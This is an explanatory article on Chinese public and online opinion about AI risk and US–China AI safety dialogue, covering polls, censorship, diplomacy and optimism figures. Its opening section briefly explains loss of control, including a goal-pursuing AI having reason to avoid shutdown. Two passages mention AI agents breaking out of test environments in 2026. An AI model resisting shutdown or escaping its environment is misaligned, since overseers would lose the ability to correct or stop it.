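# Chinese public and online opinion on AI risk and US–China AI safety cooperation

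## The question and the people whose opinion is at issue

Chinese opinion on AI risk covers what people in China think about the dangers of artificial intelligence and about the foreigners, mostly Americans, who warn of them. It matters outside China because Chinese and American companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, so any agreement to limit those systems would need both governments. The two governments resumed talks on AI in 2026 after a gap of about two years.

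Some people in China see US–China talks on AI safety as a trap, in which the country that is ahead asks its rival to slow down. Others think a "responsible major power", the official Chinese phrase for a large country that takes on global duties, ought to talk to Washington. How many people hold each view, how much they care, and whether their opinion could limit what Chinese negotiators agree to are separate questions. The evidence is uneven and consists of some polls, many online posts, and press and expert commentary published under state supervision.

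The danger at issue is an AI catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control, whether an AI system causes it or people cause it by using one. "AI risk" in everyday speech is broader and includes lost jobs, fake videos and children using chatbots to do their homework. A catastrophe could happen if a terrorist group made a pathogen with an AI model's help. It could also happen through loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Loss of control does not require malice or consciousness. A system that has learned to pursue some goal has a reason to keep running, since it achieves nothing once someone switches it off. Even a system that does not resist may be very hard to switch off if copies of it run on thousands of machines or a country's power grid depends on it.

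The idea has some acceptance in official circles in China. In May 2026, researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned that losing control of AI could trigger security problems in nuclear, biological, financial and other domains, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter issue on the Chinese debate.

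### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Food safety is *shipin anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*, and only the context tells a reader which sense applies. English speakers who work on AI policy rely heavily on the distinction. They use "safety" for keeping a system from doing harm by accident or through its own misdirected behaviour, and "security" for defence against someone who intends harm, such as a hacker, a spy or a foreign army. Chinese official usage extends the security sense to political threats, including threats to the Communist Party's rule. A Chinese headline about "AI *anquan*" might therefore concern a runaway system, a data leak, a stolen model or a chatbot that contradicts the official position on Taiwan.

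China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require an anquan ("safety" or "security") assessment for public services that could sway opinion. Much of that assessment deals with the political content of a model's answers, so a Western reader who pictures laboratory tests for bioweapons knowledge would be mistaken. But anquan doesn't always refer to censorship. The AI anquan governance framework that a government-backed standards committee published in 2024 lists the possibility that people lose control of future AI systems alongside ordinary data leaks.

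English accounts of the November 2026 meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in Shenzhen, for example, use different words for the AI risks Xi raised. In Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he asked the two countries to guard against "safety risks". The summary line of EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) has "security risks" instead. Both almost certainly translate the Chinese word *anquan*, but an American official could think of malfunctions on reading the first and cyberattacks on reading the second. Xi's next words, that AI must always remain under human control, are a better guide to his meaning than the noun.

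Sometimes both senses appear in the same essay. Cai Cuihong, who helps run an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in May 2026 that loss of control in autonomous systems belonged on the agenda with Washington. She also wrote that "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification for securitizing civilian AI", a justification she feared the Americans would use against China. A word that covers both senses also suits some risks. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, warned the same month that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, which would turn an accident into a security crisis.

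### Whose opinion it is

"China thinks" is a phrase to distrust, because four different groups of people supply the evidence.

Poll respondents are the closest group to the general public. They answer questions written by a polling firm or university, and they are the only group whose views are reported as percentages. Some may tell pollsters something other than what they privately think, which social scientists call preference falsification.

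Netizens (*wangmin*) are people who post or comment on Chinese platforms. They are self-selected rather than sampled, and most users of any platform don't post. Foreign reporters often quote them as representative of ordinary people, usually without indicating how many there were. For instance, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a clip that trended on Chinese social media in November, in which Trump pulled back the curtain of his limousine to look at the night sky. "Some Chinese netizens" took this as a sign of how safe he felt in China. That may be a fair report of what people wrote, but it doesn't indicate whether there were fifty of them or fifty thousand.

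The technology commentators and industry researchers who write about or build AI include reporters at specialist outlets, bloggers, engineers and company founders. Many of them read American research within days of its release, and much of what other Chinese readers know about Western fears of AI comes through their summaries and translations. Unlike most poll respondents, they have careers, and sometimes shares, that depend on Chinese AI doing well.

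State media are the outlets that the party-state owns or directs, such as Xinhua, People's Daily, Global Times and the broadcaster CCTV. Official experts belong in the same group. They are scholars at government think tanks and at university centres that advise the government, and their commentary appears with at least tacit approval. Examples are Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who called in January 2026 for official AI talks with Washington to resume, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. These experts' essays do not state government policy, as *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes, though they help shape the domestic debate. The essays are good evidence of what people may safely say in China, but not of what the general public believes.

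These groups overlap, since the same professor can advise a ministry and argue with strangers online. Where a person is speaking, and to whom, usually matters more than their job title.

Most netizen opinion on AI comes from five platforms with rather different crowds:

- Weibo is a microblog, roughly comparable to X, with short public posts and a ranked list of trending searches. A broad mix of people use it for news, celebrities and scandal.
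- Zhihu is a question-and-answer site where people write long replies. Its users lean towards educated city dwellers, many of them in technical jobs.
- WeChat public accounts are blog-like channels inside WeChat, the messaging app that almost everyone in China with a smartphone uses. Newspapers, ministries, companies and lone writers all run them, and readers pass the articles around in private chats that outsiders cannot see.
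- Xiaohongshu, which English speakers also call RedNote, is an app for photos, short videos and notes about shopping, travel and daily life. Young urban women have long been its core users.
- Bilibili is a video site that grew out of animation and gaming fandom. Students and people in their twenties watch long explainers there while other viewers' comments scroll across the picture.

Moderators on all five platforms delete posts that break state rules, and users know it. Some therefore self-censor before posting, leaving out or softening what they would otherwise say for fear of the consequences.

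### Government talks, 2023 to 2026

Chinese netizens and experts react to events, so the dates of official contacts matter. On 1 November 2023, China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit hosted by the British government. Its signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Two weeks later, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI.

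Those talks, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, achieved little. They produced no joint statement or follow-up project, though both delegations called them constructive, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese side used them to object to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, attributes the poor result to a mismatch: Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. This is an American account of Chinese motives, but it fits Geopolitechs' description of the Chinese delegation, which the foreign ministry's North America department led with the technical ministries in support.

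That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the only substantive result of the Biden period, and formal discussion of AI risk then stopped.

It resumed with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Its scope was vague. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning terrorists and criminals. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had proposed in more general terms that the two sides "check brakes before setting off". Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that they were hard to agree on when "we are competing with each other". Bessent thought talks might begin within four to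 eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman announced on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during trade talks in the United States. It was the first within the trade channel, but the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva more than two years earlier. Xi was in Washington on a state visit at the time, and when it ended, the two governments announced that they had agreed to a standing AI dialogue, where officials can "exchange views", and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Neither commits either country to limit what it builds.

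*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' texts. The White House wrote that the two countries had created a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote "AI Dialogue" and "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI, and does not refer to the smarter-than-human systems that researchers usually mean by the word. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government did not use it in its text.

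The dialogue has met once if the September session counts, and the phrase "next exchange" in both texts suggests that it does. The status of the planned November round is less clear. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been conversations "at a technical level" and that he had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Bessent was more optimistic the same day. In remarks quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the leaders' Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue and the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

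The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua reported Xi's remarks on human control but did not mention a session of the dialogue. The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's report does not mention military decisions, so the evidence for this agreement is the American account. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), still described the next round as due that month. The round may have taken place in the last days of November, but sources published up to the 24th cannot confirm this. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in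 Miami.

Rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent praised the military agreement and spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models in the same interview. Anyone in China who read the front-page news that week could have found support for both the "trap" view and the "responsible power" view.

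### Four attitudes that one person can hold

People who like AI can also fear it, and people who resent being lectured by Americans can still support a deal with the US. Reports on Chinese opinion often infer one attitude from another, so four attitudes need to be considered separately.

Optimism about AI means expecting it to do more good than harm, to oneself or to the country. Fear of catastrophe means believing that an AI catastrophe could really happen and feeling some worry about it. Distrust of American advocates means suspecting that the Americans who call for AI safety, whether company heads, researchers or officials, have another motive. The suspected motive is usually containment, the policy of holding back China's rise that many Chinese attribute to Washington. Willingness to cooperate means supporting the Chinese government sharing information or making agreements with the United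 States about AI risk.

Ms Lin is an invented respondent, a 38-year-old hospital pharmacist in Chengdu. AI catches prescription errors at her work and helps her son with English, and she expects it to make China richer and her own job easier. She has also read about AI agents that broke out of their test environments, and she thinks it quite possible that people will build an AI system they cannot stop within her lifetime. When an American executive calls for a slowdown, she notices that his company is in the lead and that his government will not sell China its best chips, and she concludes that the slowdown is meant to protect that lead. She would also like Beijing and Washington to have a working emergency line for AI accidents.

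None of this is contradictory, but a pollster who asked her only whether AI brings more benefits than drawbacks would record her as an optimist and could easily conclude that she wasn't worried. A foreign journalist who saw her comment under a Weibo post about chip restrictions would probably take her for a nationalist and guess that she opposed any deal.

People can distrust the Americans and still be willing to cooperate with them, as is common in diplomacy. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, when neither trusted the other. Ms Lin can want the September incident channel because she does not believe what American companies tell the public about their own systems.

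## What a Chinese poll or online post can show

Ms Lin, the invented pharmacist in Chengdu, could easily think one thing, tell a pollster another and post a third. Suppose she thinks the health ministry has let hospitals buy AI systems faster than anyone can check them. That is her private opinion, meaning what she would say if nobody could hold it against her. In a survey, she ticks "satisfied" with the government's handling of AI. That is expressed opinion, meaning what a person tells a pollster or writes for others to read. Later she posts a complaint on Weibo about one software supplier and doesn't mention the ministry. Whether anyone sees it depends on Weibo's moderators and its ranking. Visible opinion is what an outsider can still find after platforms have deleted some posts and promoted others.

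Polls measure the opinions people express to pollsters, and a search of Weibo or Zhihu finds only the opinions visible there. Neither can measure private opinion, though a survey technique called the list experiment can estimate it for a large group.

### Six surveys and the people they miss

Six surveys supply much of what outsiders know about Chinese attitudes to AI and to the United States. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) is the annual poll of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Xiao Qian, who warned about mistaking malfunctions for attacks, co-wrote it. Respondents rated seventeen threats to China, two of which involve AI. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked students at China's two most prestigious universities nine questions about AI. *Threat and Opportunity*, by Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), presents the first full wave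 of China Pulse, a poll on foreign relations. *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*, by Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, uses a telephone poll about China's place in the world.

The other two surveys cover dozens of countries. Ipsos, a French polling company, has asked about AI's benefits and drawbacks in several different years, and Corvino and Li compare their students' answers with those in its 2022 report. In 2025, the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne published a study of trust in AI.

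| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample in China | Mode | Sponsor | Missing or scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISS | 1–11 July and 5–11 September 2025 | 2,000 valid responses of 2,162; quotas for gender, age, region, urban or rural | Online | Tsinghua University | People who are rarely online |
| Corvino and Li | 18–20 April 2024 | 1,028 students: 510 at Tsinghua, 518 at Peking University | Online, through campus forums | The two authors; published by the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank | Everyone else in China |
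| Zeller and colleagues (China Pulse) | 27 October 2025 to 1 January 2026 | 2,506 adults; quotas including age, gender, region | A Chinese survey company's panel | Carter Center and Emory University (US) | People who don't join survey panels |
| Smeltz and colleagues | 25 April to 16 June 2025 | 1,002 adults; random mobile numbers | Telephone, live interviewers | Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Carter Center (US) | People without a mobile phone, or who hang up |
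| Ipsos 2022 report | November–December 2021 | About 1,000 adults under 75 | Online panel | Ipsos, for the World Economic Forum | Rural, poorer and older people |
| KPMG–Melbourne | November 2024 to January 2025 | About 1,000 adults | Online panel | KPMG and the University of Melbourne | People who don't join survey panels |

All of this fieldwork had finished by January 1, 2026, so it doesn't measure reactions to the AI talks that began later that year or to the AI agents that broke out of their test environments that summer.

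CISS and China Pulse used quotas, meaning the pollster decides in advance how many men, women, young people and so on to accept, and stops when each group is full. The sample then matches the census on those traits but may be far off on others, such as education. Truex, a political scientist at Princeton, warns in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (2025) that volunteer internet panels lean towards the urban, the young and the educated, and often include too many Party members. Some panellists answer surveys almost for a living and rush through them. Truex adds that he has never seen a project that adequately sampled Tibetans or Uyghurs. Weighting can't fix that, because there are hardly any answers to weight.

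The telephone poll comes closest to a random sample of the population. Its sampling frame held 91,806 mobile numbers, and interviewers made up to eight attempts on each number they tried, completing 1,002 interviews. The stated margin of error, about four points either way, accounts only for chance variation in who was sampled, not for any difference in views between people who hung up on a call about world affairs and those who answered the questions.

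Some questions never reach respondents. Foreign researchers have to work with an approved Chinese institution, and the authorities can ask for changes to the questionnaire. The telephone pollsters kept to foreign policy to avoid domestic sensitivities, and still left out the use of force against Taiwan, according to Brookings' *Chinese citizens' affection for Taiwanese may reduce risk of cross-strait conflict*. China Pulse did include questions about force, but it avoids domestic policy, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026). Neither poll is likely to include a question on whether Beijing itself takes enough care with AI, because that is a matter of domestic policy.

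The published numbers need checking too. Each row of CISS's threat table adds up to about 102.6%, probably because of a wrong denominator. The effect is small, enough to turn 29% into 30%. Corvino and Li's article has a larger error. Its summary gives the share of students who want the government to regulate AI as 31%, but the body gives 85.3%. The digits before the decimal point seem to have been dropped from the summary's figure.

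CISS also tested how trade news affects opinion of the United States. It gave some respondents positive, neutral or negative news reports on US–China trade, gave a control group none, and then asked everyone to rate the United States out of 100. The control group's average was about 41. The average was 35 among people who had read negative reports and 50 among those who had read neutral ones, slightly higher than among those who had read positive ones. If a few paragraphs can move the average by fifteen points, poll results about the United States may vary a lot with the trade news that week.

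### Preference falsification and how to detect it

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" to explain how regimes that seemed secure, such as the Soviet Union, could collapse so quickly. In China, people misstate their views partly out of fear of the authorities and perhaps also out of habit. Truex quotes the economist Yasheng Huang, who has run many surveys there, as saying that some respondents treat the questionnaire as an exam and try to guess the "standard" answer. Truex has never heard of anyone getting into trouble over a survey answer, but respondents can't be sure they won't.

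A list experiment lets people give an awkward answer without anyone knowing they gave it. Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people agree that "the government is handling the dangers of AI well", but suspects that many would say yes even if they disagreed. She recruits 4,000 people and randomly splits them into two equal groups.

1. The first half read three harmless statements: I drink tea most days, I flew somewhere this year, I prefer football to basketball. They report how many are true for them, but not which ones. The average is 1.5.
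2. The second half read the same three statements plus the one about the government, and also report only a number. The average is 2.1.
3. Since chance decided who went into which half, both halves should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The extra 0.6 therefore comes from the fourth statement, which means that about 60% of people agree with it.
4. The pollster puts the statement directly to another random group, and 85% agree. The gap of 25 points is her estimate of how many people say yes without meaning it.

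A reply of "2" doesn't reveal which two statements the person agreed with. The protection fails for anyone who would reply "0", because that reveals their view of the government. Designers therefore choose the harmless statements so that nearly everyone will agree with at least one. The protection also fails if respondents don't trust it or if they count on their fingers in front of the interviewer. The method needs many respondents. With 100 in each half, the true figure in this example could be from roughly 35% to 85%, while 2,000 in each half narrows the range to about 54% to 66%.

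Carter, Carter and Schick ran list experiments on political support in China online in 2020, with two samples of about 2,000 people. According to Truex, support for Xi Jinping was about 95% when they asked directly and 65 to 70% in the list experiment. An earlier online study by Robinson and Tannenberg estimated that about a quarter of respondents censored themselves. But Hickel's *Support for government in China*, which compares several such studies, reports that Wenfang Tang's experiment in a 2013 survey lowered the estimate of trust in the national government by only four points. The later estimates Hickel lists put support for the central government or its leaders at 62% to 77%.

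All of these show majority trust in the central government, but general trust does not extend to every policy. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) found majority trust in the central government even after allowing for over-reporting, but no majority support for ending the presidential term limit. People could likewise trust the government in general and privately dislike what it does about AI.

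*The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) analysed the largest of these experiments, which was part of a face-to-face household survey in 2015. Half of the roughly 12,000 respondents said how many of four groups they trusted: doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers. The other half had the same list with county or district officials added. The difference between the two halves' average answers implied that 23.4% trusted the officials. In a similar survey a year earlier that used a direct question, the figure was 37.8%. Part of that 14-point gap may come from differences between the surveys, since the direct question used a scale from 0 to 10 and the researchers had to choose which scores counted as trust.

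Researchers disagree about how common falsification is. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025), a paper on measuring repression, cites evidence that it may be more limited than scholars assume and that direct questions sometimes work better than list experiments. Respondents can misread a list, or notice the item that stands out and guess the purpose of the study. The 25 to 30 points that Carter and colleagues found for Xi Jinping are best treated as roughly a worst case for a question about AI, not as a standard correction.

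### Which answers about AI to doubt

None of these experiments asked about AI, so readers have to infer the likely distortion from how political each question is. One clue is how often people decline to answer. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) compared the rates of "don't know" and no answer on questions about the regime with the rates on harmless political questions. Truex estimates that roughly 10% of citizens are uncomfortable revealing their views of the regime.

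CISS's threat table allows a crude version of the same test. Just over 4% of respondents were "not sure" how threatening uncontrolled general AI or superintelligent AI was to China, against under 3% for the Taiwan Strait and for strategic competition with the United States. If fear were keeping people quiet, "not sure" should be more common for Taiwan and the United States than for AI. Unfamiliarity with superintelligence is the simpler explanation for the gap.

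That is only partly reassuring, because people who misstate their views still answer the question. Li and colleagues reviewed four earlier studies and found that better-educated, richer and urban respondents refuse sensitive questions less often but are more likely to misstate their views. The evidence conflicts in places, but online panels are made up largely of such people, and students at Tsinghua and Peking University are an extreme example of this group.

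Most respondents have little reason to lie about whether machines will one day outthink people, because there is no official answer to guess. Whether AI does more good than harm is a slightly more sensitive question, since the government promotes AI as a source of national strength, which makes enthusiasm the safe reply. Questions about what the government does or should do are riskier. Corvino and Li identified two of their own questions as political, one on regulation and one on working with the United States, and noted that the replies matched government preferences. Their respondents also had to give a WeChat ID to collect a payment of 3 to 20 yuan, which probably made them feel less anonymous. But Americans also favour regulating AI by large margins, so Chinese support for regulation is not in itself a sign of fear.

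Questions about the United States are harder to interpret because Beijing both accuses Washington of containment and calls for dialogue and cooperation. A respondent trying to give the standard answer would therefore say both that Americans can't be trusted and that China should work with them on AI. Ms Lin sincerely believes both, but her answers to a direct poll would be the same as those of a neighbour who is repeating the evening news.

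### What happens to a post before anyone reads it

Writers censor themselves before anyone else does, as Ms Lin did when she left the ministry out of her complaint. Self-censorship may also explain some of the omissions in Chinese versions of Western essays on AI. Nobody can measure how much people leave out for this reason.

Moderators are the second filter. In the classic study of their work, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from many Chinese sites in 2011 before censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. Harsh criticism of officials often survived, while posts about events that might bring crowds onto the streets tended to vanish, whether they supported the government or attacked it. The finding, published in 2013, is now dated and often misreported. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) lists "state criticism" as a main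 trigger for deletion, which is nearly the opposite of what the study found. It also cites work from 2019 and 2020 in which negative sentiment was the strongest predictor of censorship, even where a post touched no banned topic.

A study of 28 million censored articles found that most were unrelated to politically threatening topics, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a website that digests political science papers. Ordinary users also flag online content for removal. Over half the respondents in a survey summarised in PoliSciData's *How Citizen Reporting Makes Censorship Popular in China* said they had done so.

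These studies did not look at posts about AI, so this is a guess. A post urging taxi drivers to gather against driverless cars would be an obvious target for censors. A post predicting that superintelligence will kill everyone does not threaten any official, though censors might object to its pessimism. A post that sided with an American company against China would probably draw the most complaints from other users.

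Posts that survive then compete for attention on a list that the platform adjusts. Cui and Kertész (2022), in *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site*, recorded Weibo's Hot Search List every five minutes from May to September 2020. Most hashtags rose and fell, but some stayed at particular ranks in a way that suggested the company had pinned them there. At three of the four pinned ranks, international politics came up more often than expected. Almost no new hashtags appeared between midnight and 7 a.m., which looks more like the result of staff working hours than of an algorithm. Weibo has since added a slot above the list, often used for "positive energy", the official phrase for uplifting content.

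State media also influence Weibo's trending list from outside the company. What's on Weibo's *The Hashtagification of Chinese Propaganda* describes how outlets such as People's Daily package political messages as hashtags that users can easily share. When the internet regulator reprimanded Weibo in 2018, the company promised to "step up its cooperation with state-sponsored media", according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site. The government has also had posts written in bulk. In *Social Media and China*, King, Pan and Roberts found that posts by the so-called 50-cent party, the commentators paid to post for the government, were mostly cheerleading that changed the subject. They had expected the commentators to argue with the government's critics. So a foreign report that the clip of Trump at his limousine window "trended" could mean that millions of people searched for it, or that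 an editor chose to promote it.

People who post also differ from people who only read. About a decade ago, Hong Kong University researcher Fu King-wa estimated that ten million users wrote 94% of all messages on Weibo while some two hundred million others mostly reposted them, the South China Morning Post reported. The vocal minority seems more hawkish on foreign policy. Political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss compared five surveys and found that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish overall, and that netizens and elites were more hawkish still. Judging support for AI talks with Washington from Weibo comments would probably produce too low an estimate.

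### Reading the evidence

1. Give more weight to answers that cut against the official line. Corvino and Li's students named surveillance and loss of privacy as their biggest worry about AI, in a country whose government runs the cameras. Nobody earns credit with the authorities for saying that.
2. When an answer pleases the government, take 25 points off and see whether a majority is left. This is a stress test, and the true figure may well be higher. The students' 85% support for regulating AI passes it. The 61% who doubted that AI would develop safely without US–China cooperation do not.
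3. Before comparing two years, check that the question stayed the same. CISS added "neutral" and "don't know" options to some questions in 2025 and rescaled its older figures to fit, so a sudden change in its results may owe something to the new options.
4. Use posts to learn which arguments people make, and don't count them to find out how many people agree. A post that stays up shows that somebody could say that thing in public. If nobody seems to be saying something, the cause may be lack of interest, caution or a moderator, and the platform looks the same in each case.

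## Optimism about AI and what lies behind it

China ranks at or near the top of most international polls that ask whether people like AI. Reported figures range from 69% to more than 85%, but the surveys asked different questions, which news reports usually leave out.

### Where the figures come from

The highest figure is that over 85% of Chinese respondents see more benefit than harm in AI. It is usually attributed to Stanford because people cite it from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics from a Stanford University institute. Ipsos ran the survey between 21 March and 4 April 2025, asking people whether they agreed that AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks". The Chinese figure was nine points higher than the 78% in Ipsos's 2022 report. It is hard to check because Ipsos supplied the 2025 data for China separately and,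 as Stanford HAI notes, may not have published them itself.

In August 2026, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 published *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (roughly, "Stanford survey: 84% of Chinese respondents excited about AI, only 38% in the US"). The figures are the shares of respondents who agreed with another Ipsos statement, that AI products make them excited. The article also cites a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, in which 72% of Chinese respondents trust AI, compared with 32% of Americans.

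State media prefer a third source, almost certainly the KPMG–Melbourne study. On 6 September 2026, Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) reported that 69% of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, citing only "a recent survey". The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) had already reported the same figure from the KPMG–Melbourne study, along with 35% for the United States. That study's survey closed in January 2025, twenty months before Xinhua's article.

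| Survey | What respondents said | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2022 report | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 78% | 35% |
| Ipsos, March–April 2025 | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | over 85% | under 45% |
| Ipsos, March–April 2025 | AI products make me excited | 84% | 38% |
| KPMG–Melbourne, November 2024–January 2025 | AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |
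| KPMG–Melbourne | I am willing to trust AI at work (employees) | 73% | 52% |
| KPMG–Melbourne | I intentionally use AI at work (employees) | 88% | 48% |
| KPMG–Melbourne | Current laws and safeguards are adequate | 69% | 29% |
| Edelman | I trust AI | 72% | 32% |

Question format probably explains most of the gap between KPMG–Melbourne's 69% and Ipsos's figure of more than 85%. In the China summary of the KPMG–Melbourne study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The remaining fifth or so presumably thought they were balanced or didn't know. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a favourable statement, which pushes undecided people to choose a side, and survey respondents everywhere tend to agree with statements they are given. If all the undecided people in the KPMG–Melbourne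 survey had agreed, its figure would have been about 90%.

Wording may also matter, because "drawbacks" is milder than "risks". Timing may matter too, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, after most of the KPMG–Melbourne interviews and before any of Ipsos's. The model's success abroad was a source of great pride in China.

China's lead over the United States is real, though on several questions it may be much smaller than it looks. Some Chinese respondents may have given the safe answer, but China stays ahead in every row of the table except trust at work even after subtracting 25 points, the stress test for answers that please the government.

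### Four reasons to tick "agree"

People can agree that "AI has more benefits than drawbacks" for at least four different reasons, and Ipsos would count them all as optimists. Ms Lin, the invented pharmacist, would agree because the software at her hospital catches errors. The head of her department would agree because he thinks AI will make China strong. A trainee would agree because she is sure the hospital will keep only the staff who can use it, and another colleague would agree because he believes what the chatbot tells him.

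Some questions come closer than others to separating these meanings. Two in the KPMG–Melbourne study focus on usefulness. In that study, 89% of Chinese respondents expected AI to bring a range of benefits, and 82% had already experienced or seen some. Ipsos found that 78% of respondents in China expected AI to cut the time they need to get things done, compared with 56% worldwide.

Trust in AI's output is harder to judge. The KPMG–Melbourne measure of trust at work combines relying on what AI produces with being willing to give it information. 62% of Chinese respondents reported inaccurate results from AI, so many of those who say they trust it have presumably seen it make mistakes. They may mean only that it is right often enough to be worth using.

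Ipsos comes closest to measuring whether people think their country will gain from AI, because it asked about AI's effect on their national economy and job market. Worldwide, respondents were less confident that AI would improve these than that it would save them time. Corvino and Li asked students at Tsinghua and Peking universities a broader question. They found that 80% agreed AI would do more good than harm "for society", while 7.5% thought the harms could be greater. Neither question is about national strength, since the economy could grow without China overtaking the United States, and a student could think AI is good for humanity without caring which country leads.

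Most polls can't show whether fear of missing out lies behind apparent optimism about AI. More than 80% of Chinese respondents told Ipsos that AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years, but someone who dreads that change could agree as readily as someone who looks forward to it. The KPMG–Melbourne survey did measure this fear. Half of employees across all 47 countries said they worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI at work, so the fear is common well beyond China.

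### Explanations and how well they fit

Most explanations of Chinese optimism about AI rely on something particular to China. They can account for only part of that optimism, because people in Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore are also among the most optimistic in Ipsos's data.

People in China already feel some benefits of AI. The New York Times describes driverless taxis in more than a dozen Chinese cities, medical chatbots that spare patients a hospital queue, and assistants in map and shopping apps. Most leading Chinese models are free, and companies have given away money and luxury cars to win users. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, describes Chinese users as pragmatic people who use AI tools if they are useful and affordable.

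The finding that 82% had personally seen benefits from AI supports this account. However, 51% of the same sample had also experienced or seen harm from it, so experience should push people in both directions. According to IT之家, Bloomberg also warns against concluding from the polls that Americans use AI less. It argues that the two publics differ mainly over whether they will personally benefit and whether technology companies obey the government.

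Some of the reported enthusiasm comes from who answers online surveys. Over 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, yet Stanford HAI notes that data on whole populations show more use in richer countries. The usual skew of online panels probably explains part of this mismatch. The gaps between countries remain after adjusting for age and education, but these adjustments cannot show whether people who join internet panels like technology more than their neighbours do.

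The evidence is stronger for confidence in regulation as an explanation. In the full report of the KPMG–Melbourne study, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked whether regulation was adequate, whether the law helped make AI safe, whether existing processes protected against problems, and whether safeguards were enough to make people comfortable. On average, 69% of Chinese respondents agreed, against 29% of Americans. Across all 47 countries, belief in the safeguards correlated strongly with trust in AI (0.67, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Southeast Asia fits the same pattern. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, 70% or more of respondents in Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while the American figure, 31%, was the lowest of all. Stanford HAI's chart of those answers has no figure for China.

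People who like AI may assume that somebody has made it safe, so a correlation doesn't show which attitude comes first. Some Chinese respondents may be making this assumption. Although 69% thought the safeguards adequate, only 49% knew of any AI law or policy in China, so at least 20% thought the safeguards adequate without knowing of any. Their confidence in regulation is probably confidence in the government. Some Chinese parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit anything harmful. If 25 points of the 69% came from people giving the politically safe answer, only 44% of Chinese respondents would believe in the safeguards, which is still a larger share than among Americans.

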